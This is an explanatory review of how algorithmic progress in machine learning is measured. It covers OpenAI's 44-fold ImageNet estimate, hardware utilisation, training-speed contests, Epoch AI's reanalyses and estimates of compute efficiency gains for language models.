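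The amount of tuning can even change which method looks best. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms on nine tasks. They scored each algorithm by dividing the time allowed by the time it took to reach a target, partly using extrapolated times. With the best settings for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and an older algorithm, NAdamW, scored 1.51. With a single setting for all nine tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. So Muon is about 30% faster than NAdamW for somebody who can tune for every task, but slightly slower otherwise.

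### Why fewer operations may not save time

A chip has a peak speed, but most programs run well below it. Lavin (2024), in *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks*, relates the two like this:

running time = operations / (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

If a new network needs a tenth as many operations but uses only a tenth as much of the chip's peak speed, it takes just as long to run.

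The usual cause is memory. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and then write the results back. If a layer performs few operations for each byte it moves, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

An ordinary layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and a filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch of the picture needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each output number. MobileNet and EfficientNet rely on depth-wise layers, which compute each output channel from a single input channel and so need only 9. This removes over 99% of the arithmetic but hardly any of the memory traffic, because the layer still has as many input and output numbers as before. By Lavin's formula, the layer goes from about 1,150 operations per byte to 4.5.

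Lavin timed networks on an NVIDIA A5000 graphics chip. EfficientNet reached 5–8% of the chip's peak speed, while ConvNeXt, a later network, reached up to 35%. ConvNeXt ran faster even though EfficientNet needed fewer operations for the same accuracy.

Tests of single layers show the same pattern. The alternative to the depth-wise layer proposed in *Run, Don't Walk* (2023) performed 10.5 times as many operations per second as a depth-wise layer on a graphics chip, 6.2 times as many on an ordinary processor and 22.8 times as many on an ARM processor. Designers also tend to add channels to networks with depth-wise layers to recover lost accuracy, which slows the networks further.

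The gain in training time could be much smaller than 44-fold. Suppose AlexNet's training used a third of a chip's peak speed, as OpenAI assumed in 2018, and EfficientNet's used 7%. The 44-fold saving in operations would then be about a ninefold saving in time on the same chip. This is only an illustration, because Lavin timed trained networks classifying pictures, and training may use the chip differently.

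Better software can recover some of the loss. Lavin wrote programs that compute several layers together, so the chip doesn't have to send every intermediate result to memory and back. With these programs, his own network reached 47–55% of peak speed and ran about four times as fast as ConvNeXt at equal accuracy. An operation count is therefore a better guide to how fast a network could run with good software than to how fast it runs today.

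The 44-fold figure leaves out the savings from less precise arithmetic. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 16, so a suitable chip can move and multiply more of them per second. The figure is based on the number of operations, which doesn't change.

### Contests that record money or time

OpenAI's public record of training efficiency was never widely used, and the folder OpenAI set up for other researchers' calculations contained only a placeholder file. Contests are now the closest thing to a continuing record, although each one holds different things constant.

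| Contest | Held constant | Free to change | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | accuracy on ImageNet | network, training method, code, machine | money or time |
| AlgoPerf | networks, data, targets, machine | training algorithm | time |
| NanoGPT speedrun | text, target, machine | network, training method, code | time |
| OpenAI's 2026 contest | time, machine, file size | network, training method, code | quality of predictions |

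DAWNBench is the loosest of these. The 184-fold fall in its training price depends heavily on how wasteful the first entry was, at $2,323. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, points out that another early entry cost $1,113, which would make the fall 88-fold. Dorner also describes an entry that cut the training time from more than ten days to 18 minutes within a year. That speedup of about 800 times is too large to be a plausible measure of one year's algorithmic progress.

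At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark designed to isolate improvements in training algorithms, which include the rule for adjusting the weights and the order in which a network sees its data. Entrants can't change the networks, so the new designs behind GoogLeNet and EfficientNet would not count. The rules also limit tuning, allowing entrants either a limited number of trial settings or none.

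Ten teams submitted 18 algorithms to the first competition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that Distributed Shampoo won among the algorithms that allowed trial settings, and Schedule-Free AdamW among those that didn't. Kasimbeg and colleagues published new results for the second group in September 2026, with 13 entries running on four A100 chips. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, though it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. The runner-up was in effect a well-tuned version of AdamW, a standard method from the 2010s. This suggests that general-purpose training algorithms have improved rather slowly, at least for people who can't retune them for each task. Each entry's score depends on how the others did, so the scores don't give a yearly rate.

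Even in this contest, scores depend partly on how the algorithm is coded. Muon requires some compute-intensive matrix arithmetic at every step, and in the simplest version of the program, every chip repeats all of it. Dividing the work among the chips raised Muon's score from 0.38 to 0.42 with the same settings.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight H100 chips. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so the time halved every 4.4 months.

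Most of this gain came early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record had fallen to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. From January 2025 to March 2026, the time halved only about once. Gains since then have been smaller. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reports 81.2 seconds in May, and a post listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) claims 77.34 seconds in June.

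The hardware stays the same, but the speedup includes gains that a count of operations would miss, because contestants have combined new network designs and training rules with 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication between chips. The LessWrong post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the contest suffers from benchmark hacking, meaning changes that help with this test and little else. METR adds that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion.

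Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar comparison in money. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that he could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). He used newer chips, so the 600-fold fall includes progress in hardware. Multiplying OpenAI's 44-fold gain by the gain from Moore's law gives a similar fall of 484-fold, but the tasks and years differ, so this is weak confirmation.

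Documentation for Karpathy's project hosted on Mintlify lists a later run that used 8-bit arithmetic and took 2.76 hours, compared with 3.04 hours for the $73 run.

OpenAI ran a contest in March and April 2026 that limited computation and compared performance, the reverse of its ImageNet study. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a model that fitted into 16 megabytes, and the contest's Mintlify page ranks them by how well their models predicted text. To get an efficiency factor from this ranking, a researcher would also have to know how much the score improves with extra computation.

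### Progress before AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown think their 44-fold figure is too low, mainly because they started counting from AlexNet. No earlier system had reached its accuracy. Matching it in 2011 with a much bigger version of an existing system could have taken far more computation than AlexNet did. That reduction in computation would also be algorithmic progress, but the figure leaves it out.

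Hernandez and Brown give the game of Go as an example. DQN was an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation, or more. For still earlier programs that tried every possibility, the factor would be astronomical. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

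The reasoning is sound, but the 100 and the 1,000 are guesses, because nobody trained the systems of 2011 on that scale. Hernandez and Brown propose estimating the missing gain with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how a method's performance improves with more computation. This requires extrapolating far beyond anything researchers tried at the time. If the old method's accuracy levels off below the target, no amount of computation is enough and the factor is infinite.

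Integer programming has the same difficulty, even though researchers ran the old solvers. Koch and colleagues therefore refused to give a single speedup that included the problems those solvers couldn't finish.

The answer also depends on which old method one scales up. The missing factor may be huge when measured against the methods that most vision researchers used in 2011. But if Yann LeCun was right that AlexNet was largely his older type of network, a larger version of that network might have come fairly close to AlexNet, and much of what researchers lacked before 2012 was computing power.

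So a factor of 44 is a reasonable estimate of how much the compute needed to repeat a known result fell. It may be far too low as an estimate of all the algorithmic progress in image recognition, but multiplying it by 100 wouldn't correct it, because no measurement supports the 100.

### Translation, games and reinforcement learning

Hernandez and Brown also looked for efficiency gains outside image recognition and found faster ones.

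| Task | Old and new system | Efficiency factor | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| The same, with a higher target | GNMT, Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

Each row compares only two systems, so no row shows a trend. For the first row, Hernandez and Brown estimated that Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train and the Transformer 3.3 × 10^18. The Transformer's designers told them that it had matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its training, so the gain is 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or about 61-fold. OpenAI's public record lists this Seq2Seq system as an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined. Some of the gain may therefore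 come from replacing several networks with one.

The Go figure is based on an estimate that AlphaZero's whole training took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it reached the same level with about 8 times less computation. Both programs came from DeepMind, so the figure describes one group's work over one year.

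The Dota result is the weakest. OpenAI trained the original program for ten months, during which the game's makers changed the game about every two weeks and OpenAI altered the network. The rerun started from scratch with the final network and the final version of the game, so part of the fivefold saving comes from leaving out development work. The ImageNet comparison leaves out that work for both of the networks it compares. A halving time of 25 days would also mean a 25,000-fold gain every year. Hernandez and Brown say the rates for Go and Dota belong to a different regime from those for image recognition and translation.

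Dorner made a much more systematic study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He measured sample efficiency, or how much experience a program needs to reach a given score. One sample might be a single frame of a video game. Sample efficiency matters especially for robots, because they collect experience slowly and can break while doing so.

Dorner took his data from training curves in published papers. For a set of 57 Atari games, the number of samples needed to reach a target score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which early program set the target. For tasks in which a program learns to move a simulated body, the number halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images.

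These rates look similar to the 16 months for ImageNet, but they measure savings in samples rather than operations. A program can get more out of each sample by processing it repeatedly. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 Atari program, more than ten times as sample-efficient, mostly by changing its settings so that it learned more often from each sample. One version used 32 times as much computation per sample, so if it needed exactly a tenth as many samples, its total computation rose about threefold.

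Dorner couldn't retune the older programs, and their designers may have had little reason to save samples, since simulated experience is easy to generate. Some of the measured progress could therefore reflect growing interest in sample efficiency. Like Hernandez and Brown, he also didn't count what researchers used during development. He warned against extrapolating the fastest trends, because if one of them continued, a program could learn to make a simulated body walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

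## The 2022 reanalysis of ImageNet results and the choice of threshold

Early readers of OpenAI's study differed on how surprising it was. Flo, a contributor to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, summarized the study and saw it as strong evidence against the idea that there had been little algorithmic progress. The writer Gwern, in *May 2020 News* (2020), found the 44-fold gain unsurprising. Gwern wrote that the first prototype is never the best one, and that with enough computation and time people work out how they should have built it.

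If AlexNet was a prototype, it is a fairly easy target for later networks to match, and a harder target might give a different rate. Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, made this their main objection to OpenAI's method. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with a little more computation, which makes progress look small, but they may never reach a hard one, which makes progress look unlimited.

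### How the threshold changes the answer

Two hypothetical learning curves show the problem. Suppose an old method can approach but never reach 80% accuracy, and a new method, introduced seven years later, can approach but never reach 90%. With one unit of computation, each is 20 percentage points below its limit, and every tenfold increase in computation halves that gap.

| Threshold | Old method needs | New method needs | Efficiency factor | Halving time |
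|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.26 | 4 | 43 months |
| 70% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 25 months |
| 75% | 100 | 2.6 | 38 | 16 months |
| 77.5% | 1,000 | 4.8 | 210 | 11 months |
| 80% | no amount is enough | 10 | infinite | none |

Every row compares the same methods at a different accuracy threshold. The choice of threshold matters because the factor by which the new method reduces computation varies with the level of accuracy.

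The measured gain also depends on the direction of the comparison, as it does in the two chess matches for measuring software progress. If an old method reaches 60% with one unit of computation and a new one reaches 70%, the new method might need only a quarter of a unit to reach 60%, a fourfold gain, while the old method might need ten units to reach 70%, a tenfold gain. OpenAI measured the first kind of gain, which is the smaller in this example. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that people often confuse the two, and that there is little experimental evidence on how much they differ. The measured gain can depend just as much on the choice of old method. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, when gains depend on scale, progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another.

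### Two thresholds on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu measured performance by top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which a network's first choice of category is correct. AlexNet's published top-1 accuracy is about 63%, though one passage in their paper gives it as 36.7, which is the error rate. In an appendix, they estimated how quickly the required computation fell for five levels of accuracy. The halving time was 7.72 months at 60% accuracy, 7.46 at 70%, 6.71 at 80%, 5.35 at 84% and 0.67 at 88%. The longest halving time is about 11 times the shortest, which is their evidence that the estimate can vary roughly tenfold.

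Hernandez and Brown had the same worry, so they made what they called a shallow investigation of a second threshold, ResNet-50's accuracy. They found a halving time of 17 months, compared with 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, and were surprised that the two were so close.

Both findings can be true, because nearly all of the tenfold variation comes from the 88% threshold, and ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is only about 77%. Interpolating between Erdil and Besiroglu's figures gives a halving time of 7.6 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 6.9 months at ResNet-50's. The same proportional change would shorten OpenAI's 16 months to about 14.5, a difference that could easily be missed when comparing two networks.

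The 17-month halving time is also hard to reproduce. Hernandez and Brown give a tenfold gain in training efficiency over four years, which implies a halving time of 14.5 months. The actual gap between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet was about three and a half years, which would make the halving time less than 13 months. They also report that the computation needed to run a network of ResNet-50's accuracy fell tenfold in three and a half years, and give that halving time as 13 months. If the training gain was eightfold, as the entries in OpenAI's public record suggest, the halving time for training was about 14 months.

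The higher threshold seems to show somewhat faster progress than the 16 months at AlexNet's level only because the two rates cover different years. When ResNet-50 came out at the end of 2015, GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with the fewest operations. EfficientNet later did it with about a tenth as many, so the gain over these years was about tenfold at both AlexNet's level and ResNet-50's. This is better support for OpenAI's choice than the published 16 and 17 months, though it still depends on a handful of networks.

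### A formula instead of a threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to many published results. They used 124 image-recognition models, with at most three from any paper. For each model, they recorded the year of publication, the number of training images, the final accuracy and the total training computation, not just the computation needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

The formula treats accuracy as the product of two terms:

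accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C measures effective computation and D measures effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the terms multiply, a model with too little computation or too few pictures does badly, however much it has of the other. Random noise accounts for the remaining differences between models.

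Each term has a starting value, a yearly gain from better methods, and a gain from using more of the resource. With the fitted coefficients, they are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(pictures)

The formula expresses computation and the number of pictures as multiples of what AlexNet used, which was 4.7 × 10^17 operations and 1.28 million pictures. For AlexNet, both logarithms and the years since 2012 are therefore zero. The formula then gives an accuracy of σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the published 63%.

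The formula resembles the scaling laws for language models. When accuracy is high, the error is approximately the sum of a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that shrinks with more data. Better methods reduce the computation part by about 15% a year and the data part by about 2%.

The formula also explains why the 88% threshold gave such an extreme result. In 2012, σ(D) was 0.86 for a model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 86%, however much computation it used. By these coefficients, the methods of 2012 would have needed about 50 times AlexNet's computation to reach 70%, about 100,000 times to reach 80% and about 450 million times to reach 84%. By the same coefficients, no method could have reached 88% with ImageNet's pictures alone until 2023.

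As a threshold approaches the limit, even a tiny improvement in the use of data saves an enormous amount of computation. The coefficients closely reproduce the halving times for the four lower thresholds, but the 0.67-month halving time comes from the region where the formula is least reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that a hard enough threshold can make progress look unlimited, but their own estimates for the two thresholds OpenAI used differ by about 10% rather than tenfold.

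### From the coefficients to a rate

A year of better methods adds 0.159 to C. Doubling the computation adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of progress is therefore worth about one and a half doublings, and the time for one doubling is

ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years

which is about eight months. No threshold appears in this calculation because a year adds the same amount to C at every level of accuracy. The calculation leaves out the small yearly gain in D, which is what makes the appendix's halving times depend on the threshold.

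Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months. To estimate the uncertainty in their rate, they used bootstrapping, drawing new sets of models at random from the original set and fitting the formula again to each one. The nine months is the mean of these estimates, rounded from 8.95. The estimates have a long tail of slow rates, which probably explains why their mean is higher than the eight months from the main fit.

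The calculation assumes natural logarithms, although the paper just writes "log". With logarithms to base 10, the same coefficients would give a halving time of 3.5 months, which doesn't fit the reported nine. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* restates the rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, which also matches a halving time of nine months. The natural logarithm also explains the paper's statement that better methods expand the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% each year. This is growth measured in natural logarithms, so the yearly factor is e^1.01, or about 2.7, rather than the doubling that ordinary growth of 100.96% would mean.

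The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over the seven years of OpenAI's record, a halving time of nine months compounds to a gain of about 670-fold, instead of 44-fold. The slow end of the interval gives a 10-fold gain and the fast end gives 13 million-fold. OpenAI's 16 months is well inside the interval, so the reanalysis doesn't contradict it, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) say in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the post that introduced their paper.

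The 2022 reanalysis gives two reasons why its central estimate is faster than OpenAI's. One is that OpenAI used AlexNet's accuracy as its threshold, which is low. This can't explain much of the difference, because the reanalysis's appendix gives a halving time of about 7.6 months at that level, less than half of OpenAI's 16 months.

The other reason is that their method captures improvements in the software that runs networks on chips, such as faster libraries for matrix arithmetic. This is plausible for some of the models. Faster libraries make no difference where Erdil and Besiroglu counted operations directly. But for other models they estimated the number of operations by multiplying the training time by the chip's peak speed, and often assumed that the chip ran at 30% of that speed. If better libraries let later models use 40%, the estimate would be too low for those models, and they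 would look more efficient than they were. This would raise the measured rate of progress even if the methods needed no fewer operations.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much methods, computation and data each contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known models. The answer depends on the order in which one changes these factors, as it did when Fichte and colleagues changed both the machine and the SAT solver. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

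For example, suppose a new model comes out four years after AlexNet and uses 100 times the computation but the same pictures. By the fitted formula, accuracy rises from 60.7% to 78.1%. Methods add 10.4 points if they change before the computation does, but only 6.9 if they change after it, because there is less error left to remove. The average is about 8.7 points, so methods get half of the credit. With three factors, the average is over six possible orders.

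| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

ResNeXt-101 is a later relative of ResNet-50, and ViT-H/14 is a large vision transformer. ViT-H/14 and BiT-L both learned from many more pictures than the standard ImageNet set contains. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the overall split as roughly 45% algorithms, 45% computation and 10% data. (Their table seems to contain a slip. It gives the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but other rows imply 13.8.)

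Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and computation more in the later ones. Their formula assumes a constant yearly gain from algorithms, so the share of progress due to algorithms can fall only because later models used much more computation and data, not because algorithms improved more slowly. They chose a constant rate because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress really was constant.

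The shares also don't show what would have happened if computing power had stopped growing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter argued that because algorithms account for a large share of progress, halting the growth of training runs would at most roughly double the time until advanced AI. Another replied, much as Hanson had suggested, that better algorithms come from spending a lot of computation on experiments. The first commenter answered that most such experiments are small. The shares can't be used to resolve this disagreement, because the dataset includes only the computation used to train each finished model.

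Most of the gains from algorithms came from using computation better. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, 59.7% of the improvement came from better use of computation and 5.2% from better use of data. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, the figures were 38.3% and 5.4%.

This result is weaker than these percentages suggest. The yearly gain in D is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so the models don't show whether methods got better or worse at using data. More than half of the models learned from the same 1.28 million pictures, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of having more pictures. The others usually learned from a larger collection first and then from ImageNet, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to account for this difference in the formula, but the fit didn't improve.

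### Weaknesses of the fit

A set of 124 models is small for a formula with six coefficients and a noise term. Several different combinations of coefficients fit the results about equally well, and 2–5% of the bootstrap fits produced a different combination from the rest. To keep the estimates reasonable, Erdil and Besiroglu added priors, which are assumptions about likely values that penalize extreme coefficients. Without priors, about 5% of the fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu chose the strength of the priors by testing how well the formula predicted the results of models left out of the fit. This procedure is sensible, but the resulting coefficients partly reflect assumptions.

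The formula also treats better methods and more computation as substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the two researchers said they had assumed this rather than learned it from the data. To test it, they would have needed models that used unusual amounts of computation for their time, and hardly anyone trains these. The researcher was comfortable using the formula to estimate progress over the past decade, but wouldn't trust it outside the range of the observed models. The 100,000-fold and 450 million-fold figures for 2012 methods are far outside that range.

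The estimated rate of algorithmic progress will also be too low if the laboratories with the most computation in a given year tend to have the best methods, because the formula then attributes to computation some of what the methods achieved. The estimate will be too high if researchers with little computation tend to have the more efficient methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded two kinds of model that were central to OpenAI's study. They left out retrained copies of earlier networks, such as Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet, because they found the reported results unreliable and thought that copies might benefit from later software. They also left out networks found by architecture search, because these probably respond differently to extra computation. This removes EfficientNet, the last network in OpenAI's record. Removing EfficientNet can't explain the faster rate, because OpenAI's halving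 time hardly changes if its record stops a year earlier. But the two exclusions mean that the studies use largely different evidence.

Both still depend on ImageNet, which the researcher on LessWrong called "just a bad benchmark". At least 1–2% of its pictures probably have wrong labels, but the formula assumes that accuracy can reach 100%. Researchers can also adapt their methods to ImageNet in ways that don't help with other pictures, and the formula would count some of this as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu used ImageNet because nobody had tested the older models on better benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues later applied the same approach to language models, they had over 200 results.

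## Estimates for language models, 2024 to 2026

During pre-training, the main phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. A fixed loss, or level of prediction error, can serve as the performance threshold, as a fixed accuracy does on ImageNet.

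Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models tested on Penn Treebank or on two collections of Wikipedia articles, all long-standing standard tests. For 231 of them, they had the loss, the publication date, the number of weights and the amount of training text. They used at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 more.

They started from a known scaling law for transformers:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

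L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become, and A, B, α and β are constants. They added time to this formula by replacing N and D with effective values that grow by a constant percentage each year, so a 2020 model counts as having more weights and more text than a 2015 model of the same actual size. In most versions they left out E, because they could not estimate it well from their data and including it made little difference to the rate.

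Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so savings in weights and savings in text multiply. If the weights needed for a given loss halve every T_N months and the text needed halves every T_D months, the halving time for compute, T_C, follows from

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

For example, if the weights needed halve every 24 months and the text every 12, the compute needed halves every 8.

The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a yearly factor of 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3), which people often round to three. The halving time is close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu found for ImageNet. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

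### The 22,000-fold gain

The study's best-known number is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* dates this gain to 2012–2023, but Ho and colleagues give it for 2014–2023, because the earliest model whose training compute they knew came out in 2014. At a halving time of 8.4 months, the compute needed falls about 7,400-fold in nine years, 20,000-fold in ten and 54,000-fold in eleven, so the number fits ten full years. The 95% interval for ten years runs from about 340-fold to 100 million-fold.

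Nobody has observed a gain of this size. Ho and colleagues call the number a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Other researchers have since disputed the number, mainly because the gains may depend on how much computation a model uses.

Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same ten years, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute. Part of that 42% comes from better training text, because the formula counts any reduction in the text a newer model needs as algorithmic progress, whether it came from better methods or more carefully chosen text.

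### One scale for many tests

A low loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks made of such tasks are more informative, but models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and then it can't show further progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and a different group of colleagues dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each of which had taken at least four of the benchmarks, and fitted

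score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet formula. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models with scores on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the scale can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

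The scale needs a fixed point, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. By the formula, the two models should score close together on WinoGrande, at 83% and 93%, but much further apart on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, at 23% and 88%.

To convert gains in capability into savings in compute, Ho's group needed k, the rise in capability per unit of log compute. They estimated it from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family has four models of different sizes, trained with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute. The average k across the families gives the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

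The three families disagree, which is the main reason for the wide range around the sixfold figure. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20 and implies a fourfold fall each year, with an interval from 1 to 10. LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and implies a 20-fold fall, with an interval from 7 to 50. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If computation adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the yearly rise (0.40 with LLaMA 3.1's k, compared with 0.26 with LLaMA 2's), and matching that rise with computation alone takes far more of it. The group distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the range from 1 to 50 depends on twelve models from one company.

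The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. The group got the sixfold figure by following the most capable models at each date. When it instead followed the models with the best methods, judged by capability after adjusting for computation, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

### Catching up with a known result

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a level of performance that some system has already reached. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is an example. Progress at the frontier is the amount by which better methods raise the best performance anyone can get from a given amount of computation.

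Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that catch-up progress for language models was 16- to 60-fold a year. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he identified each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier one. He then fitted a line through these models to estimate how quickly the required compute fell.

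The full version of Scher's post gives very different rates for different scores. The yearly fall was about 9-fold at a score of 20, 17-fold at 30, 26-fold at 35, 30,000-fold at 45 and only twofold at 50. The median is 16. Averaging the logarithms of the same results, with weights that Scher chose subjectively, gives 57, which he rounded to 60.

No line has more than eight models on it, and some have only two. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

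A commenter on LessWrong suspected that two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, largely determined Scher's results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. The commenter withdrew the claim.

Scher also compared two models from the Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute and came out seven and a half months later, a rate of about 40-fold a year. The newer model generates long reasoning before it answers, and the extra tokens made it more expensive to run. But the two models were about equally good before the additional training that taught them to answer users, so longer answers can't explain the whole reduction in training compute.

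Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. To make this testable, he predicted the least compute a model would need to score 65 by 29 September 2026, compared with a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. His central guess was a 20th as much, and the critical commenter's was about a 13th. They disagreed more about whether to call all of this reduction algorithmic progress than about how large it would be.

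### Why catching up can be faster

Part of the disagreement is about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation needs a trained teacher, it reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not give the leading laboratory a way to surpass its best model.

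The Rosetta Stone group dropped distilled models from its main estimate for a related reason: their capabilities may owe a lot to computation outside the final training run. Scher kept them because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Each choice suits the question its author asked. Distilled models are also hard to exclude reliably, since developers often don't reveal how they made a model.

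Training after the main run also raises the catch-up figure, because it improves a model's scores and those gains count as progress. Scher's compute figures mostly leave out this training, but the omission matters little because he thought it added less than 10% to the compute for the vast majority of his models. His rate should be higher than the 2024 rate, which covers only pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step, improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute.

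Some of the progress may be specific to the tests. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks in which a model has to use other software. Hardly anyone trained models for this in 2023, which partly explains why older models do badly on the index.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how much the choice of models matters. They studied the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies and models. The shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

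They then looked only at the model that reached a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) with the least compute. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. If these falls took the whole 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, the yearly factors are about 6 and 63, compared with 3.5 for the average model in the same dataset.

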